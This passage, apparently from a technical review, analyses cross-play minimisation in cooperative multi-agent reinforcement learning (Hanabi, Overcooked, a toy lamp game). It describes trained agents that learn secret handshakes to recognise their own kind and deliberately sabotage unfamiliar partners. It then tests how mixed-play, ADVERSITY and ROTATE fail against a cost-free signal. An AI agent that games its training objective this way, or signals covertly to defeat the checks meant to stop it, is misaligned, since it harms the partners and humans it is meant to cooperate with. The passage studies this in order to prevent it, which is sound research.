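The second agent had also learned something useful. It averaged 1.128 with a scripted partner that broke ties by moving left, compared with the first agent's 0.384. With a partner that broke ties by moving right, as the first agent mostly did, it averaged −0.656. The low cross-play score therefore reflected both a real difference in convention and sabotage, which can't be separated using the score alone. Sarkar and colleagues address this with mixed-play, which switches an agent into self-play without notice after a random mixture of earlier moves.

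Charakorn and colleagues wrote on a poster that LIPO gives agents an incentive to act adversarially toward agents that behave differently, and that such agents might refuse to go along with a human user. They hoped that a separate adaptive agent, trained with these partners, would learn to comply with whatever its partner was doing. That may work when the partner insists on its own recipe, but if the partner has stopped cooking, the adaptive agent has nothing to comply with. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes self-sabotage as a general failure of adversarial training in cooperative games. An agent rewarded only for a low joint score can block the task without recognising its partner.

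### Saboteurs in Hanabi

The fullest measurements come from Hanabi. In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) tried to train skilled agents whose conventions differed from those of a given agent, the "repulser". They began with a simplified version of LIPO. Their "self-play worst response" agents trained in self-play for three quarters of their games and with the repulser for the rest. In the games with the repulser, the training program reversed the sign of every reward. The partner never changed during a game.

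Cui and colleagues did this with four repulsers. Rank Bot came from Other-Play training and prefers hints about a card's number, while Color Bot prefers hints about its colour. Clone Bot imitates human players. The fourth came from Off-Belief Learning, a training method that discourages private codes. They trained three agents independently for each repulser.

The new agents achieved the intended scores, averaging between 23.82 and 23.90 out of 25 in self-play and essentially 0 with their repulsers. But Cui and colleagues also counted how often an agent played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. This rarely happens by accident. The Off-Belief Learning agent does it about 0.06 times per game in self-play, while the worst-response agents did it more than twice per game with three of the four repulsers. It is the quickest way to lose, because each misplayed card loses the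 team a life and the third wipes out the whole score. The worst-response agents were responsible for 2.67 of the three lives lost per game.

The agents averaged 1.14 sabotages with Color Bot. That count is probably too low, because a colour hint alone seldom proves that a card is unplayable, and an agent can do as much harm by blindly playing unhinted cards, which are not counted.

The agents also sabotaged games with partners other than their repulsers, averaging 1.57 sabotages per game with the three other agents, which they had never met. They scored close to zero with almost every stranger, though in one set of pairings two of them scored about 10 with Rank Bot. They had therefore learned to recognise themselves rather than the one agent they had trained against. Hanabi players can only give hints, play cards or discard them, so the agents must have recognised each other through those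 moves. Cui and colleagues don't isolate the moves that gave strangers away, but the high self-play scores suggest that signalling lost the agents few points.

Agents trained against the same repulser in independent runs usually couldn't play together either. Those trained against Rank Bot averaged only 0.64 points when paired with agents from other runs. This low score suggests that the agents in each run learned their own arbitrary way of recognising their own kind. If Rank Bot's conventions had one natural opposite, separate runs should have tended to find it.

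### Hiding the partner's identity

Cui and colleagues' solution, ADVERSITY, builds on Off-Belief Learning, a 2021 method by Hengyuan Hu and colleagues that deals with private codes. Such a code can form when a Hanabi player happens to discard more often if its partner's newest card is playable. The partner begins to play that card after a discard, the team scores, and the reward strengthens both habits. After enough rounds, a discard means "play your newest card", though nothing in the rules connects the two.

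Off-Belief Learning breaks this loop by changing the cards a player can't see. When it is a player's turn, the training program keeps everything the player has observed but redeals the player's hidden hand as if all earlier moves had been random. A random player discards regardless of what its partner holds, so a discard doesn't make the partner's newest card any more likely to be playable in the new deal. The program carries out the player's move in this fictitious game, lets the partner reply, and trains on the resulting rewards. Training therefore no longer rewards playing the newest card after a discard. Hints remain informative because the new hand has to agree with them, so a card hinted to be a 1 is a 1 in every possible deal.

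An agent trained this way uses only verifiable information, which limits its skill, so the method trains agents in levels. At the second level, training deals the hidden cards as if the first-level agent had made the earlier moves. The third level does the same with the second-level agent, and so on. Conventions can develop, but they start from verifiable information and are similar across runs.

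ADVERSITY adds the repulser to this. At each decision, with probability 1 − λ, the training program redeals the hidden cards as if the adversary's previous level had made all the earlier moves, lets a copy of the adversary reply, and counts the rewards as usual. With probability λ, it redeals them as if the repulser had made all the earlier moves, lets the repulser reply, and reverses the rewards. Cui and colleagues call the second kind of step a repulsive transition. Sarkar and colleagues use the term "belief reinterpretation" for redealing the hidden cards to fit what the agent has seen. λ starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.08 per level until it reaches zero.

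The random choice doesn't depend on anything the agent has seen. The chance that the next reward is reversed is always λ, so a strange hint from the partner is no evidence that the agent should start trying to lose. The agent can only lower the repulser's score by choosing moves that agents of its own kind understand and the repulser misreads, which is much closer to what a developer means by a different convention.

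The table compares the two methods. Scores are points out of 25, and each figure averages three training runs.

| Repulser | Worst response: score with repulser | Worst response: score between runs | Worst response: sabotages per game | ADVERSITY: score with repulser | ADVERSITY: score between runs | ADVERSITY: sabotages per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 0.64 | 2.36 | 1.94 | 24.09 | 0.06 |
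| Color Bot | 0.01 | 1.36 | 1.14 | 2.98 | 10.93 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 0.00 | 6.22 | 2.17 | 7.48 | 21.38 | 0.05 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 0.00 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 9.07 | 8.33 | 0.09 |

ADVERSITY agents averaged between 23.94 and 24.22 in self-play, so they gave up no skill. Their sabotage counts are about what mistakes and risky bets would produce, and they caused 1.42 of the three lives lost, roughly half. If the score with the repulser were the only measure of diversity, the saboteurs would count as the more diverse set.

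The agents trained against Rank Bot are the clearest success. They used colour hints to mark playable cards, where Rank Bot prefers numbers, and they scored about 2 with Rank Bot but about 20 with Color Bot and the Off-Belief Learning agent, neither of which they had trained with. Those from separate runs played almost as well with each other as with themselves. By contrast, agents trained against Color Bot or the Off-Belief Learning agent often failed with their counterparts from other runs, so either there are several ways to differ from those two agents, or some arbitrary conventions survived. Cui and colleagues say ADVERSITY's main limitation is that it takes a lot of compute, which makes large collections of agents hard to produce.

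### Belief reinterpretation and a free channel

Belief reinterpretation requires hidden information. In Hanabi, many different deals fit what a player has seen, and the program can nearly always find one that makes the partner's moves reasonable. It failed to find one in less than 1% of cases, and discarded those attempts. In Sarkar and colleagues' version of Overcooked, the players see everything, so if a plate is lying untouched in the middle of the kitchen, no hidden information could make this look like ordinary self-play. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that ADVERSITY would fail in such games, because some observations are possible only with an unfamiliar partner.

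Cui and colleagues tested ADVERSITY only in Hanabi, which has no free channel, so we can only infer how it would affect one. At its first level, ADVERSITY deals the hidden cards as if earlier moves had been random. If each Hanabi player also had a lamp, a random player would show green a quarter of the time, whatever cards its partner held. A player would therefore learn nothing about its hand from seeing green, and a colour code for cards could not start at that level.

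Dealing new cards does less against a colour used as a badge, because it changes what the player can't see, while the lamp is in plain view. A red lamp is still red after the new deal, so an agent whose own kind always shows green can still tell that something is unusual. The random choice of sign protects the partner, because red no longer predicts that the rewards have been reversed.

In the lamp game itself, where there is nothing to deal again, one can calculate how far that protection goes. (ADVERSITY assumes that players take turns, so the calculation borrows only its random choice of partner.) Let A be the repulser, and suppose an agent has just seen a red lamp. Let q be the probability that a partner of its own kind would work in this situation. Idling earns 0. Working earns a point with probability (1 − λ)q, and it costs a point with probability λ, since A always works and the reward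 is then reversed. The expected value of working is

(1 − λ)q − λ

With λ at 0.25, working after a red lamp is better than idling by 0.5 if partners of the agent's own kind also work then, and worse by 0.25 if they idle. The agent should therefore do what its partners do, so either habit sustains itself. Working becomes worthwhile once q, the probability that a partner works after red, exceeds one third. This threshold falls as λ falls, to about 0.01 when λ is 0.01, so at the later levels working is worthwhile even if a partner works only occasionally after red.

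That repair depends on red lamps appearing in training. The program collects its games by having the adversary play with itself, and if the adversary always shows green, it rarely experiences what follows red. The method removes the reward for sabotage, but an existing habit of sabotage could survive because training rarely tests it. The same gap in training let agents use the plate handshake with little loss of reward.

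### Robson's secret handshake

Evolutionary game theorists had studied recognition by free signals long before, and they usually treat it as beneficial. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, asked how a population could escape from a poor convention. In a simple version, individuals meet at random and score 2 if both follow a new convention, 1 if both follow the old one, and 0 if they differ. Everyone starts with the old convention. A mutant that always follows the new one scores 0 with nearly everyone it meets, so it dies out, even though everyone would be better off if the whole population switched.

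The mutant also has what Robson called a secret handshake, a signal that nobody else uses and that doesn't lower the mutant's score. It follows the new habit with partners that show the signal and the old habit with everyone else. It scores 1 with ordinary members of the population, as they do with each other, and 2 with other mutants. If 1% of the population are mutants, the mutants average 1.01 and the others average 1. The mutants spread until they have replaced the old population, and the average score rises from 1 to 2.

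Policy B in the lamp game follows the same rule. In a population that shows red and always idles, it behaves like Robson's mutant, earning 0 with the idlers, as they do with each other, and 10 with its own kind. The mutants don't strictly need the signal in this easy game, since they lose nothing by working with an idler. In a population of A, which shows red and always works, each of B's meetings with a stranger yields 10 points less than it could have. B recognises its own kind in the same way in both populations, so the effect on welfare depends on how it treats strangers compared with how it could have treated them. Robson's mutant treats strangers as well as their own convention allows, while B refuses full cooperation when A offers it.

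Evolution would not favour B in the second population. If 1% of the agents are B and the rest are A, B scores 0.1 on average and A scores 9.9. B's share grows only once it exceeds half of the population. Cross-play minimisation produces B even when no agents are B at the start, because the training objective rewards B when agents of other types score poorly with it, and this reward does not depend on how often B meets them.

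Robson concluded that mutants that recognise each other by a signal would gain only temporarily in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The mutants prosper at first by cooperating with each other, but then impostors appear that show the signal and defect, and they do even better. When two players share one reward, an impostor gains nothing by exploiting its partner, so impostors don't destabilise the handshake as they do between rivals.

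The mutants also need a signal that the old population isn't using. Suppose the old population in the first example spreads itself evenly over four colours and ignores them. A mutant that uses green to recognise its own kind will mistake a quarter of the old population for fellow mutants and score 0 with them, so it averages about 0.75 while rare and can't spread. But because the old population ignores colours, its use of them can drift, and green may disappear by chance. *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication* (Kim and Sobel, 1995) uses this kind of drift to explain how populations with common interests can reach the efficient outcome. *Co-evolution of Pre-Play Signaling and Cooperation* (Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms, 2011) models finite populations and finds that having more signals without any prior meaning helps cooperators avoid defectors.

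## Why mixed-play stops costly handshakes but not free ones

To sabotage strangers, an agent has to find out during the game that its partner is one. CoMeDi (Cross-play optimized, Mixed-play enforced Diversity), the training method that Sarkar and colleagues propose, makes acting on that discovery risky. It keeps cross-play minimisation and adds mixed-play episodes, which begin like a game with a stranger and switch without warning to a game with the agent's own kind. An agent that sabotages one of these episodes loses its own reward.

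### How a mixed-play episode works

The part of the stranger goes to π*, the earlier agent that scores best with the new agent π.

A mixed-play episode has two phases. The first lasts a random number of steps, from one to the whole game. At each of these steps, the program flips a coin for each player to decide whether π or π* chooses that player's move, and it discards the rewards. After that, π chooses for both players until the game ends, and the program trains on these later steps as if the game had started there. The agent is not told when the second phase begins.

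Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

L(π) = −J(π, π) + α J(π, π*) − β J_M(π, π*)

J_M is the average total reward from the second phase of mixed-play, and β is its weight. When β is zero, this is plain cross-play minimisation.

In ordinary self-play, a cook that uses a plate as a handshake never sees the plate left untouched. In mixed-play, it does whenever π* controlled the other cook for the first few seconds. π may have taken over the other cook by then, so a cook that idles loses the soup that two copies of π could have made.

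An untouched plate is still evidence that the partner is a stranger, so mixed-play penalizes sabotage but doesn't make it impossible, and β sets the size of the penalty. Unlike ADVERSITY, mixed-play doesn't depend on hidden information, so it can work in Overcooked. Sarkar and colleagues left it out of Blind Bandits, where handshakes are impossible.

### Balance Beam at four weights

In Balance Beam, players lose a fifth of a point for each unit of distance between them, and stepping off the line loses them a point for every step left in the game. They see the result of the first move before they make the second, so they can use the first as a handshake and the second for sabotage. Sarkar and colleagues trained one agent without mixed-play and its counterparts at three positive mixed-play weights. The agent trained without mixed-play stepped off the line in 16% of its games with a stranger.

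| Mixed-play weight β | Self-play | Cross-play with first agent | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score | With left-biased partner | With right-biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% | 1.128 | −0.656 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% | 1.272 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% | 1.384 | 0.128 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% | 1.232 | 0.160 |

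The smallest positive weight already stops the second agent from stepping off the line, but the agent still makes some poor moves in self-play to keep its cross-play score down. At a weight of 0.5, it plays perfectly in self-play. It also complements the first agent well, scoring 1.384 with the left-biased scripted partner, while the first agent scores 1.368 with the right-biased one. At a weight of 1, a quarter of the games between the two agents are perfect. Sarkar and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection, because the second agent has started to follow the first agent's convention. The table has one figure per weight and no error bars, so the small drop in self-play score from 0.5 to 1 could be chance.

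The cross-play score rises with every increase in β, so by that measure alone the saboteur again looks the most diverse.

### The study with 25 people

The Overcooked study tested mixed-play on people. Sarkar and colleagues trained one population of eight agents with β at 0 and another with β at 1, keeping α at 0.5, and then trained a general-purpose agent on each population. In each of two kitchens, the 25 participants played two 40-second rounds with each of these general-purpose agents and each of two comparison agents.

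In Coordination Ring, a kitchen where the cooks easily get in each other's way, people paired with the mixed-play agent delivered 3.68 dishes on average, compared with 2.48 for people paired with the agent whose population had trained without mixed-play. Eight other people who played with an expert human averaged 3.25. The gap was smaller in Cramped Room, where the layout leaves less room for different conventions, with averages of 4.72 with the mixed-play agent and 4.28 with the other. The mixed-play agent also did better with simulated partners, in eight of ten combinations of kitchen and partner.

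Good faith may not explain the whole difference, because the mixed-play agents were also better cooks, and a better cook will help people whether or not its training included saboteurs. In Coordination Ring, the weakest of the eight agents trained with mixed-play scored 4.92 in self-play, while the strongest of those trained without it scored 4.56. Among the general-purpose agents, self-play scores were 5.36 dishes with mixed-play and 3.06 without it.

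It is also unclear how much the variety of conventions mattered. In Coordination Ring, the play of 20 of the 25 participants mostly matched the first convention in the population, which ordinary self-play had found. Yet the agent trained by self-play alone did much worse with people. Nobody followed a single convention throughout, and Sarkar and colleagues think that learning several conventions made their agent better at handling departures from any of them.

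Lauffer and colleagues found that CoMeDi agents still sabotage unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, but researchers continue to use the method. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) use it as one of four algorithms to produce the learned teammates in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*.

### What mixed-play assumes

Mixed-play works only if an agent loses reward by repeating its handshake after the switch. In Overcooked it does, because a cook can't cook while moving plates around to signal. Sarkar and colleagues point out that mixed-play fails when agents have cheap talk that the task doesn't need, because "handshakes can be re-established at every timestep, effectively bypassing the mixed-play optimization". They offer no proof or experiment, but the claim is easy to check by calculation in the lamp game.

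Let the earlier agent be policy A, which always shows red and always works, and set α to 1. The first phase lasts 1 to 10 steps, with each length equally likely, so the second phase lasts 0 to 9 steps and averages 4.5. A copy of A scores 10 in self-play, 10 in cross-play and 4.5 in mixed-play. Its loss is −10 + 10 − 4.5β = −4.5β. Mixed-play removes a saboteur if it gives the saboteur a loss higher than −4.5β.

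### Two handshakes that cost reward

Without the lamps, players who see each other's choices can still use idling as a handshake. Policy C idles at step 1 and then works only if its partner idled too. It scores 9 in self-play and 0 with A.

In mixed-play, step 1 always falls in the first phase. Each player's move at that step comes from C, which idles, or from A, which works, with equal probability. Both players idle one time in four. Otherwise at least one copy of C takes the other for a stranger and refuses to work for the rest of the game. C therefore keeps only a quarter of the available 4.5 points, which is 1.125, and its loss is

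−9 − 1.125β

The copy of A has the lower loss once β exceeds 9/3.375, or about 2.67.

Policy D is meant to avoid this by repeating the handshake. It idles on every odd step, and works on an even step only if its partner has just idled. In self-play it earns a point on each even step, for a total of 5, and with A it earns nothing.

D recovers quickly from a confusing start. If the switch comes after an even step, the two copies perform a fresh handshake on the next step and earn every point still open to them. That gives 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, depending on when the switch comes. If it comes after an odd step, the handshake just made has only one chance in four of having succeeded. The next step is then worth a quarter of a point, and the totals are 4.25, 3.25, 2.25, 1.25 or 0.25. The average over all ten cases is 2.125, so D's loss is

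−5 − 2.125β

D earns nearly twice as much as C in mixed-play, but its self-play reward is four points lower. The copy of A therefore overtakes D at a lower β (about 2.11) than it overtakes C.

These thresholds apply only to C and D. An agent that works for four steps and performs its handshake at the fifth survives until β reaches about 3.28. But a large enough β makes a copy of A better than any saboteur that relies only on past moves. The coin flips in the first phase can, by chance, produce exactly the history the saboteur would have seen in a game with A. To earn the full mixed-play reward, the saboteur must work after every such history, so it would also work when its partner really is A.

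The β needed to eliminate C depends on α. Sarkar and colleagues suggest an α of 0.5 and a β of 1 as reasonable for most games. With α at 0.5, β must exceed about 1.19, so at the suggested settings C would still have a slightly lower loss than the copy of A, −10.125 against −9.5.

### A handshake that costs nothing

Policy B, which always shows green and works only after seeing green, still scores 10 in self-play and 0 with A. When the second phase of mixed-play begins, both players light green lamps before they choose, so both work at once and keep working. It makes no difference what happened in the first phase. B earns the full 4.5 points, and its loss is

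−10 − 4.5β

This is 10 lower than the loss of a copy of A at every β, because the mixed-play terms are equal and cancel. For other values of α, the difference is 10α. B also has the highest possible mixed-play score, so it is still the best policy under the objective when mixed-play is added.

| Policy | Handshake | Self-play | Cross-play with A | Mixed-play | Loss at α = 1 | Copy of A has lower loss if |
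|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | none | 10 | 10 | 4.5 | −4.5β | |
| C | idles at step 1 | 9 | 0 | 1.125 | −9 − 1.125β | β > 2.67 |
| D | idles on odd steps | 5 | 0 | 2.125 | −5 − 2.125β | β > 2.11 |
| B | green lamp at every step | 10 | 0 | 4.5 | −10 − 4.5β | never |

The coin flips make everything before the switch an unreliable guide to the current partner. A lamp that lights up after the switch is perfectly reliable, and in the lamp game the players always see one before they choose. B only has to look at that lamp, so taking away its memory would not rule it out. It would rule out C, which has to remember the first step.

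Sarkar and colleagues' rule of thumb for choosing β would also miss the problem. They advise setting β so that the mixed-play score is slightly below half the self-play score, as a sign that two copies can carry on smoothly from any point. C fails this check badly, with 1.125 points in mixed-play and 9 in self-play. B passes it with 4.5 and 10, the same scores as a copy of A.

The calculation treats lighting a lamp and choosing Work or Idle as parts of one step, so the switch never falls between them. If the program counted them as separate steps, half of the switches would fall there. Two copies of B would then have to choose after the coin flips had picked their lamps, and three times in four at least one lamp would be red and they would lose the point. This would lower B's average mixed-play score by 0.375, and a weight above about 27 would remove B. Even if every switch fell between lamp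 and choice, the weight would have to exceed 13. The largest weight that Sarkar and colleagues used was 1.

### Whether training would find the free handshake

A policy with a low loss does no harm if training never reaches it. But the route to B has no obvious barrier. Suppose a new agent always works and shows red with probability p at each step. It now starts to idle occasionally, with a small probability ε, after its partner shows red. Its cross-play score with A falls by 10ε. Its self-play score falls by about 20pε, because either copy may see red and spoil the step, and its mixed-play score falls by about 9pε. The change lowers the loss if

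10α > (20 + 9β) p

With both weights at 1, this holds whenever p is below about 0.34. An agent that shows the four colours equally often, as an untrained one might, would benefit from the first small act of sabotage. Its copies would then do better by avoiding red, which lowers p and reduces the loss from further sabotage.

With α at 0.5 and β at 1, p has to fall below about 0.17 first. The reward doesn't keep the colours evenly spread while the agent ignores them, so p could drift that low by chance. The calculation gives only the direction of the first step, and a real learning program is noisy, so it might take a long time to find B, or it might settle on something else.

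### When the earlier agent shows random colours

A is easy to recognise because it always shows red. Suppose instead that A picks one of the four colours at random at each step and still always works. B mistakes A for its own kind a quarter of the time, so the two earn 2.5 points together. With α at 1, B's loss rises to −7.5 − 4.5β. A copy of the random-coloured A still has a loss of −4.5β, so B's loss is still lower, by 7.5 points, at every β.

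B would make fewer mistakes if it refused to work for the rest of the game after seeing any colour but green. The random-coloured agent would then earn only about a third of a point with it. Mixed-play discourages this change, because the first phase usually contains a lamp of the wrong colour, and two copies of the changed agent then refuse to work with each other. Their average mixed-play score is about 0.54, and their loss is roughly −9.67 − 0.54β, which is lower than B's only while β is below about 0.55. At higher weights, training favours B, which checks its partner afresh at every step, but both agents refuse to work with strangers.

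More colours make recognition more accurate. With n equally likely colours, B and the random-coloured agent earn 10/n points together, so with 100 symbols a stranger would send the right one only once in 100 steps on average. All this assumes that choosing green loses an agent no more points than choosing any other colour.

### Self-play inside a simulator

*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* presents a more efficient alternative to CoMeDi. To find the most compatible earlier agent, CoMeDi must keep playing new games with all of them, so each update takes more work as the population grows. The new method does most of its training in a simulator. One version, XPM-Sim, uses the exact rules of the game, while the other, XPM-WM, learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what happens next and the resulting reward.

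Neither version uses the coin-flipping phase. The program records states from real games between the new agent and an earlier one, then simulates self-play from those states. Mixed-play provides one such starting state per episode, while the simulator can start from every state in a recorded game.

The paper compared methods in the task from the LIPO experiments where two moving points have to meet at a landmark. It added a boundary that ends the game if either point crosses it, so an agent can sabotage a stranger by heading straight for the edge. Agents trained with LIPO, which has no protection against handshakes, ended 59% of their cross-play games this way, averaged over eight agents. The same average was 9% for CoMeDi and about 1% for XPM-Sim. Most of CoMeDi's average came from its last agent, which ended 57% of its games this way.

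The comparison may be unfair to CoMeDi, because the mixed-play weight was 0.25, a quarter of what Sarkar and colleagues suggest. CoMeDi agents also scored higher in self-play, at 30.67 against 21.50 for XPM-Sim. The count includes only agents that leave the area, so it would miss an agent that stayed away from its partner without leaving.

In the lamp game, the simulated version relies on the same assumption as mixed-play. If two copies of B start from any state reached in a game between B and A, both show green on the next step, both work, and they earn every remaining point. Adding more starting states doesn't help, because B does equally well from all of them. The exception is again a start between lamp and choice with a red lamp already lit, where B would lose a point.

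None of the paper's tests has a dedicated signalling channel, so they don't show what would happen with one. In Overcooked, XPM-WM agents averaged 12.36 dishes in self-play and 0.42 in cross-play, compared with 9.35 and 2.80 for CoMeDi. The paper takes XPM-WM's wider gap as evidence of diversity. But it measured sabotage only in the landmark task, on the grounds that it is hard to define in more complex games, so the low cross-play score in Overcooked could come from diversity or sabotage.

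Its study with 40 people found similar scores for general-purpose agents trained on LIPO, CoMeDi and XPM-WM populations. Since LIPO does not use mixed-play, this is some evidence that mixed-play is not important for human partners. The result fits poorly with the large gain that Sarkar and colleagues measured. However, the general-purpose agents in the later study had a memory and may have learned to cope with partners that stop cooperating.

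### A password or an act of sabotage

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) also continues self-play from states that arise with a stranger, but in a different training loop. It alternates between improving a general-purpose agent and creating a new teammate for it. It rewards the teammate for regret, the difference between what the teammate's best partner would earn with it and what the general-purpose agent earns.

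Wang and colleagues tested the idea in a five-step game where two players earn a point by matching on one of two moves, and a third move loses a point and ends the game. A teammate that maximised regret only from the start of the game was almost certain to choose the third move in over a third of the 341 possible situations. With ROTATE, the probability was close to zero in all of them. ROTATE also did best in five of six larger tests, which used a foraging game and five Overcooked kitchens. CoMeDi was the strongest of the older methods, which they attribute to the similarity between mixed-play and their own objective.

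ROTATE has two safeguards relevant to handshakes. In every state that training visits, it rewards a teammate for playing so that some partner could still do well with it from there. It also measures regret from states that the teammate reached with its own best partner. When a stranger takes over from that partner, the teammate can't use an earlier handshake to tell the two apart, so it can't rely on a single signal at the start.

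B gets past both safeguards. A partner that shows green earns every remaining point with B, no matter what happened earlier, so B is always competent. If A takes over halfway through a game between two copies of B, A shows red at the next step and earns nothing.

B isn't sabotage by Wang and colleagues' definition, under which an objective encourages sabotage if a teammate can gain by lowering what any partner could earn from some point on. C does this because no partner can get it to work again after a failed handshake. B only requires a green lamp, so it looks like an agent with an unfamiliar convention. Wang and colleagues consider low scores with such an agent desirable because the general-purpose agent can learn from it.

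In the lamp game, the general-purpose agent would learn a password. An agent that copied its partner's last colour would lose at most the first step with B and earn at least 9 points. It would do equally well with a version of B that required blue or yellow. But B's successors could require a colour that changes from step to step according to a private rule. The general-purpose agent would then have to learn each new rule, even though the work itself had stayed the same.

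## What free signals do to measures of diversity

A sound diversity measure should show no diversity among lamp-game agents that earn the full 10 points, because they all work at every step. Statistical measures compare what agents do, so they count differences in lamp colour as well as differences in work. Reward-based measures compare how well agents score together, so they ignore lamp colour unless it affects the score. An agent can make colour affect the score by working only when its partner shows the right colour. The lamp-game values below are calculations, not results from trained agents.

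### Comparing actions in the same situation

Derek and Isola (2021), in *Adaptable Agent Populations via a Generative Model of Policies*, introduced ADAP, a method in which one neural network produces a whole population of policies. To keep the policies apart, ADAP uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Sarkar and colleagues write its diversity term as

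C = average of exp( −KL( π₁(s) ‖ π₂(s) ) )

where π₁(s) is the set of probabilities that policy π₁ gives to the possible actions in situation s. The average runs over situations and over pairs of policies. If two policies always act alike, the KL divergence is 0 and C is 1. If they never choose the same action, the divergence is infinite and C is 0. Training tries to make C small.

Policy A always shows red and always works, while a second policy always shows blue and always works. If a lamp and the choice that follows it count as one action, the two policies never act alike, so C is 0. It would also be 0 if one of them always worked and the other always idled. Counting the lamp and the choice separately raises C for the two working policies only to 0.5, because they still differ in half of their decisions.

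Trained policies usually keep some randomness, but this has little effect on the diversity bonus. If two policies each show their own colour 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time, the KL divergence between them is 4.39 and C is 0.012. Two agents that always work and pick colours at random start with C at 1. They can earn almost the entire diversity bonus by settling on different colours, and their score stays at 10.

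*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) uses the average KL divergence directly and warns that it has no upper limit, which can stop training from converging. In the lamp game, raising each agent's share of its own colour from 97% to 99.7% increases the divergence from 4.4 to 6.9. The bonus keeps growing as the colours become purer, although a second term in the measure counteracts this by rewarding randomness.

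### Comparing whole games

Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compare whole games instead of single actions. Their measure, TrajeDi, generalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_τ P(τ | πᵢ) log₂ [ P(τ | πᵢ) / P̄(τ) ]

Here τ is one possible course of a game, P(τ | πᵢ) is its probability when policy πᵢ plays with a copy of itself, and P̄(τ) is the average of that probability over all n policies. The result measures, in bits, how much watching one game reveals about which policy is playing. Two policies that never produce the same game reach the maximum of 1 bit, and n such policies reach log₂ n.

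The red and blue workers reach 1 bit of diversity, because the first lamp identifies which worker is which. A population with one worker for each of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 colour sequences would reach 20 bits, even though every member works at every step.

Lupu and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They warn that nearly identical policies can reach the measure's maximum through trivial differences, such as a single action in a long game, and they add a discount γ between 0 and 1 to address this. At γ = 1, the measure compares whole games, and at γ = 0 it compares each step separately and averages the results. Two workers whose colours differ at only one step in ten are 1 bit apart at γ = 1 and 0.1 bits apart at γ = 0. But workers can show different colours at every step without losing any reward, and they are then 1 bit apart at any γ. Setting γ to 0 does limit how diverse a large population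 can look, because each lamp has four colours and colours alone can therefore contribute at most 2 bits.

TrajeDi trains its population together with a common best response, which is one extra agent that has to play well with every member. A best response to a partner is a policy that scores at least as well with that partner as any other policy.

Lupu and colleagues tested the idea in a one-step game where one player picks one of ten rows and the other one of ten columns. The first column pays 1 with either of the first two rows. Each of the other eight rows pays 1 with a single column and almost nothing with the rest. So two agents that pick different rows can share a perfect partner only if those are the first two rows. The diversity bonus made the common best response choose the first column in every run, so partners from separate runs scored as well together as in self-play. Without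 the bonus, they scored only slightly better than chance.

A free lamp would remove the reason for this success. Both members of a population could pick the seventh row and its matching column, then show different colours. They would earn every point and the full diversity bonus. The same strategy would score equally well with any of the other seven isolated rows, so the objective would no longer favour the first column, and separate runs could settle on different answers.

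The TrajeDi diversity bonus helped in Hanabi, which has no free channel. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) trained a common best response to a pool of Other-Play agents, and adding TrajeDi raised its cross-play score from 23.66 to 24.09 out of 25. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) still uses TrajeDi's divergence term, applying it within each population it trains on several versions of a game's reward.

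*Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) compares agents' observed behaviour instead of their joint actions. Part of its measure rewards a population when the policy in control can be identified from the state of the game. If the state includes the lit lamps, four workers with four colours are as easy to tell apart as before.

### Near-duplicates in a population

A population can also look diverse by the average distance between pairs of policies when it is only a few clusters of near-identical policies. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points this out and instead measures diversity by the determinant of a matrix of the similarities between all pairs, which is zero if any two policies are identical.

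If the similarities include colour, the determinant for four workers of different colours is 1, the highest possible value. Adding a fifth worker that repeats a colour lowers it to 0. If the similarities exclude colour, the determinant is already 0 for the first four. The determinant therefore detects duplicates, but someone still has to decide which differences make two policies distinct.

*AutoQD* (2025) presents a more recent method for finding diverse behaviours and also tests whether those behaviours are useful. It changes the friction or mass in a simulated walking task and counts how many policies in a population still perform well. At high friction, populations from AutoQD and the determinant method did better than those from a rival method that had done best at lower friction. This count can still include policies that succeed in the same way. The task has one walker with no partner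 to signal to, so it doesn't test free signals.

### The same fault without a channel

Statistical measures can go wrong even when agents have no way to communicate, as in Blind Bandits. Each player makes three moves, and earning the easy reward fixes only two of the six. Two agents can therefore both earn it and still make opposite moves in the four that are free. If all six moves count equally, those differences lower ADAP's term from 1 to about a third. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between whole games reaches its maximum as soon as one free move differs. The effect of free moves on these measures helps explain why, in ten runs by Sarkar and colleagues, agents trained with ADAP's term almost always settled on the easy reward rather than the harder one.

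The measure gives agents some incentive to seek the harder reward, because an agent pursuing it could differ from the first agent in all six decisions. Consistent with this, a larger diversity weight sometimes led an agent to the harder reward, but it also made training less stable. In Balance Beam, where each move affects the score, ADAP did find a second agent that was less compatible with the first, averaging 1.808 in self-play and 0.392 with the first agent.

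Poor play can also count as diversity. In the Overcooked kitchen Coordination Ring, the ADAP population included agents that delivered nothing in self-play and others that delivered nearly five dishes. A general-purpose agent trained on this population averaged 2.24 dishes with people, little more than the 2.08 for an agent trained by self-play alone. In Cramped Room, the ADAP-trained agent did worse than the self-play agent, with 3.36 dishes against 3.68.

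### Best-response diversity

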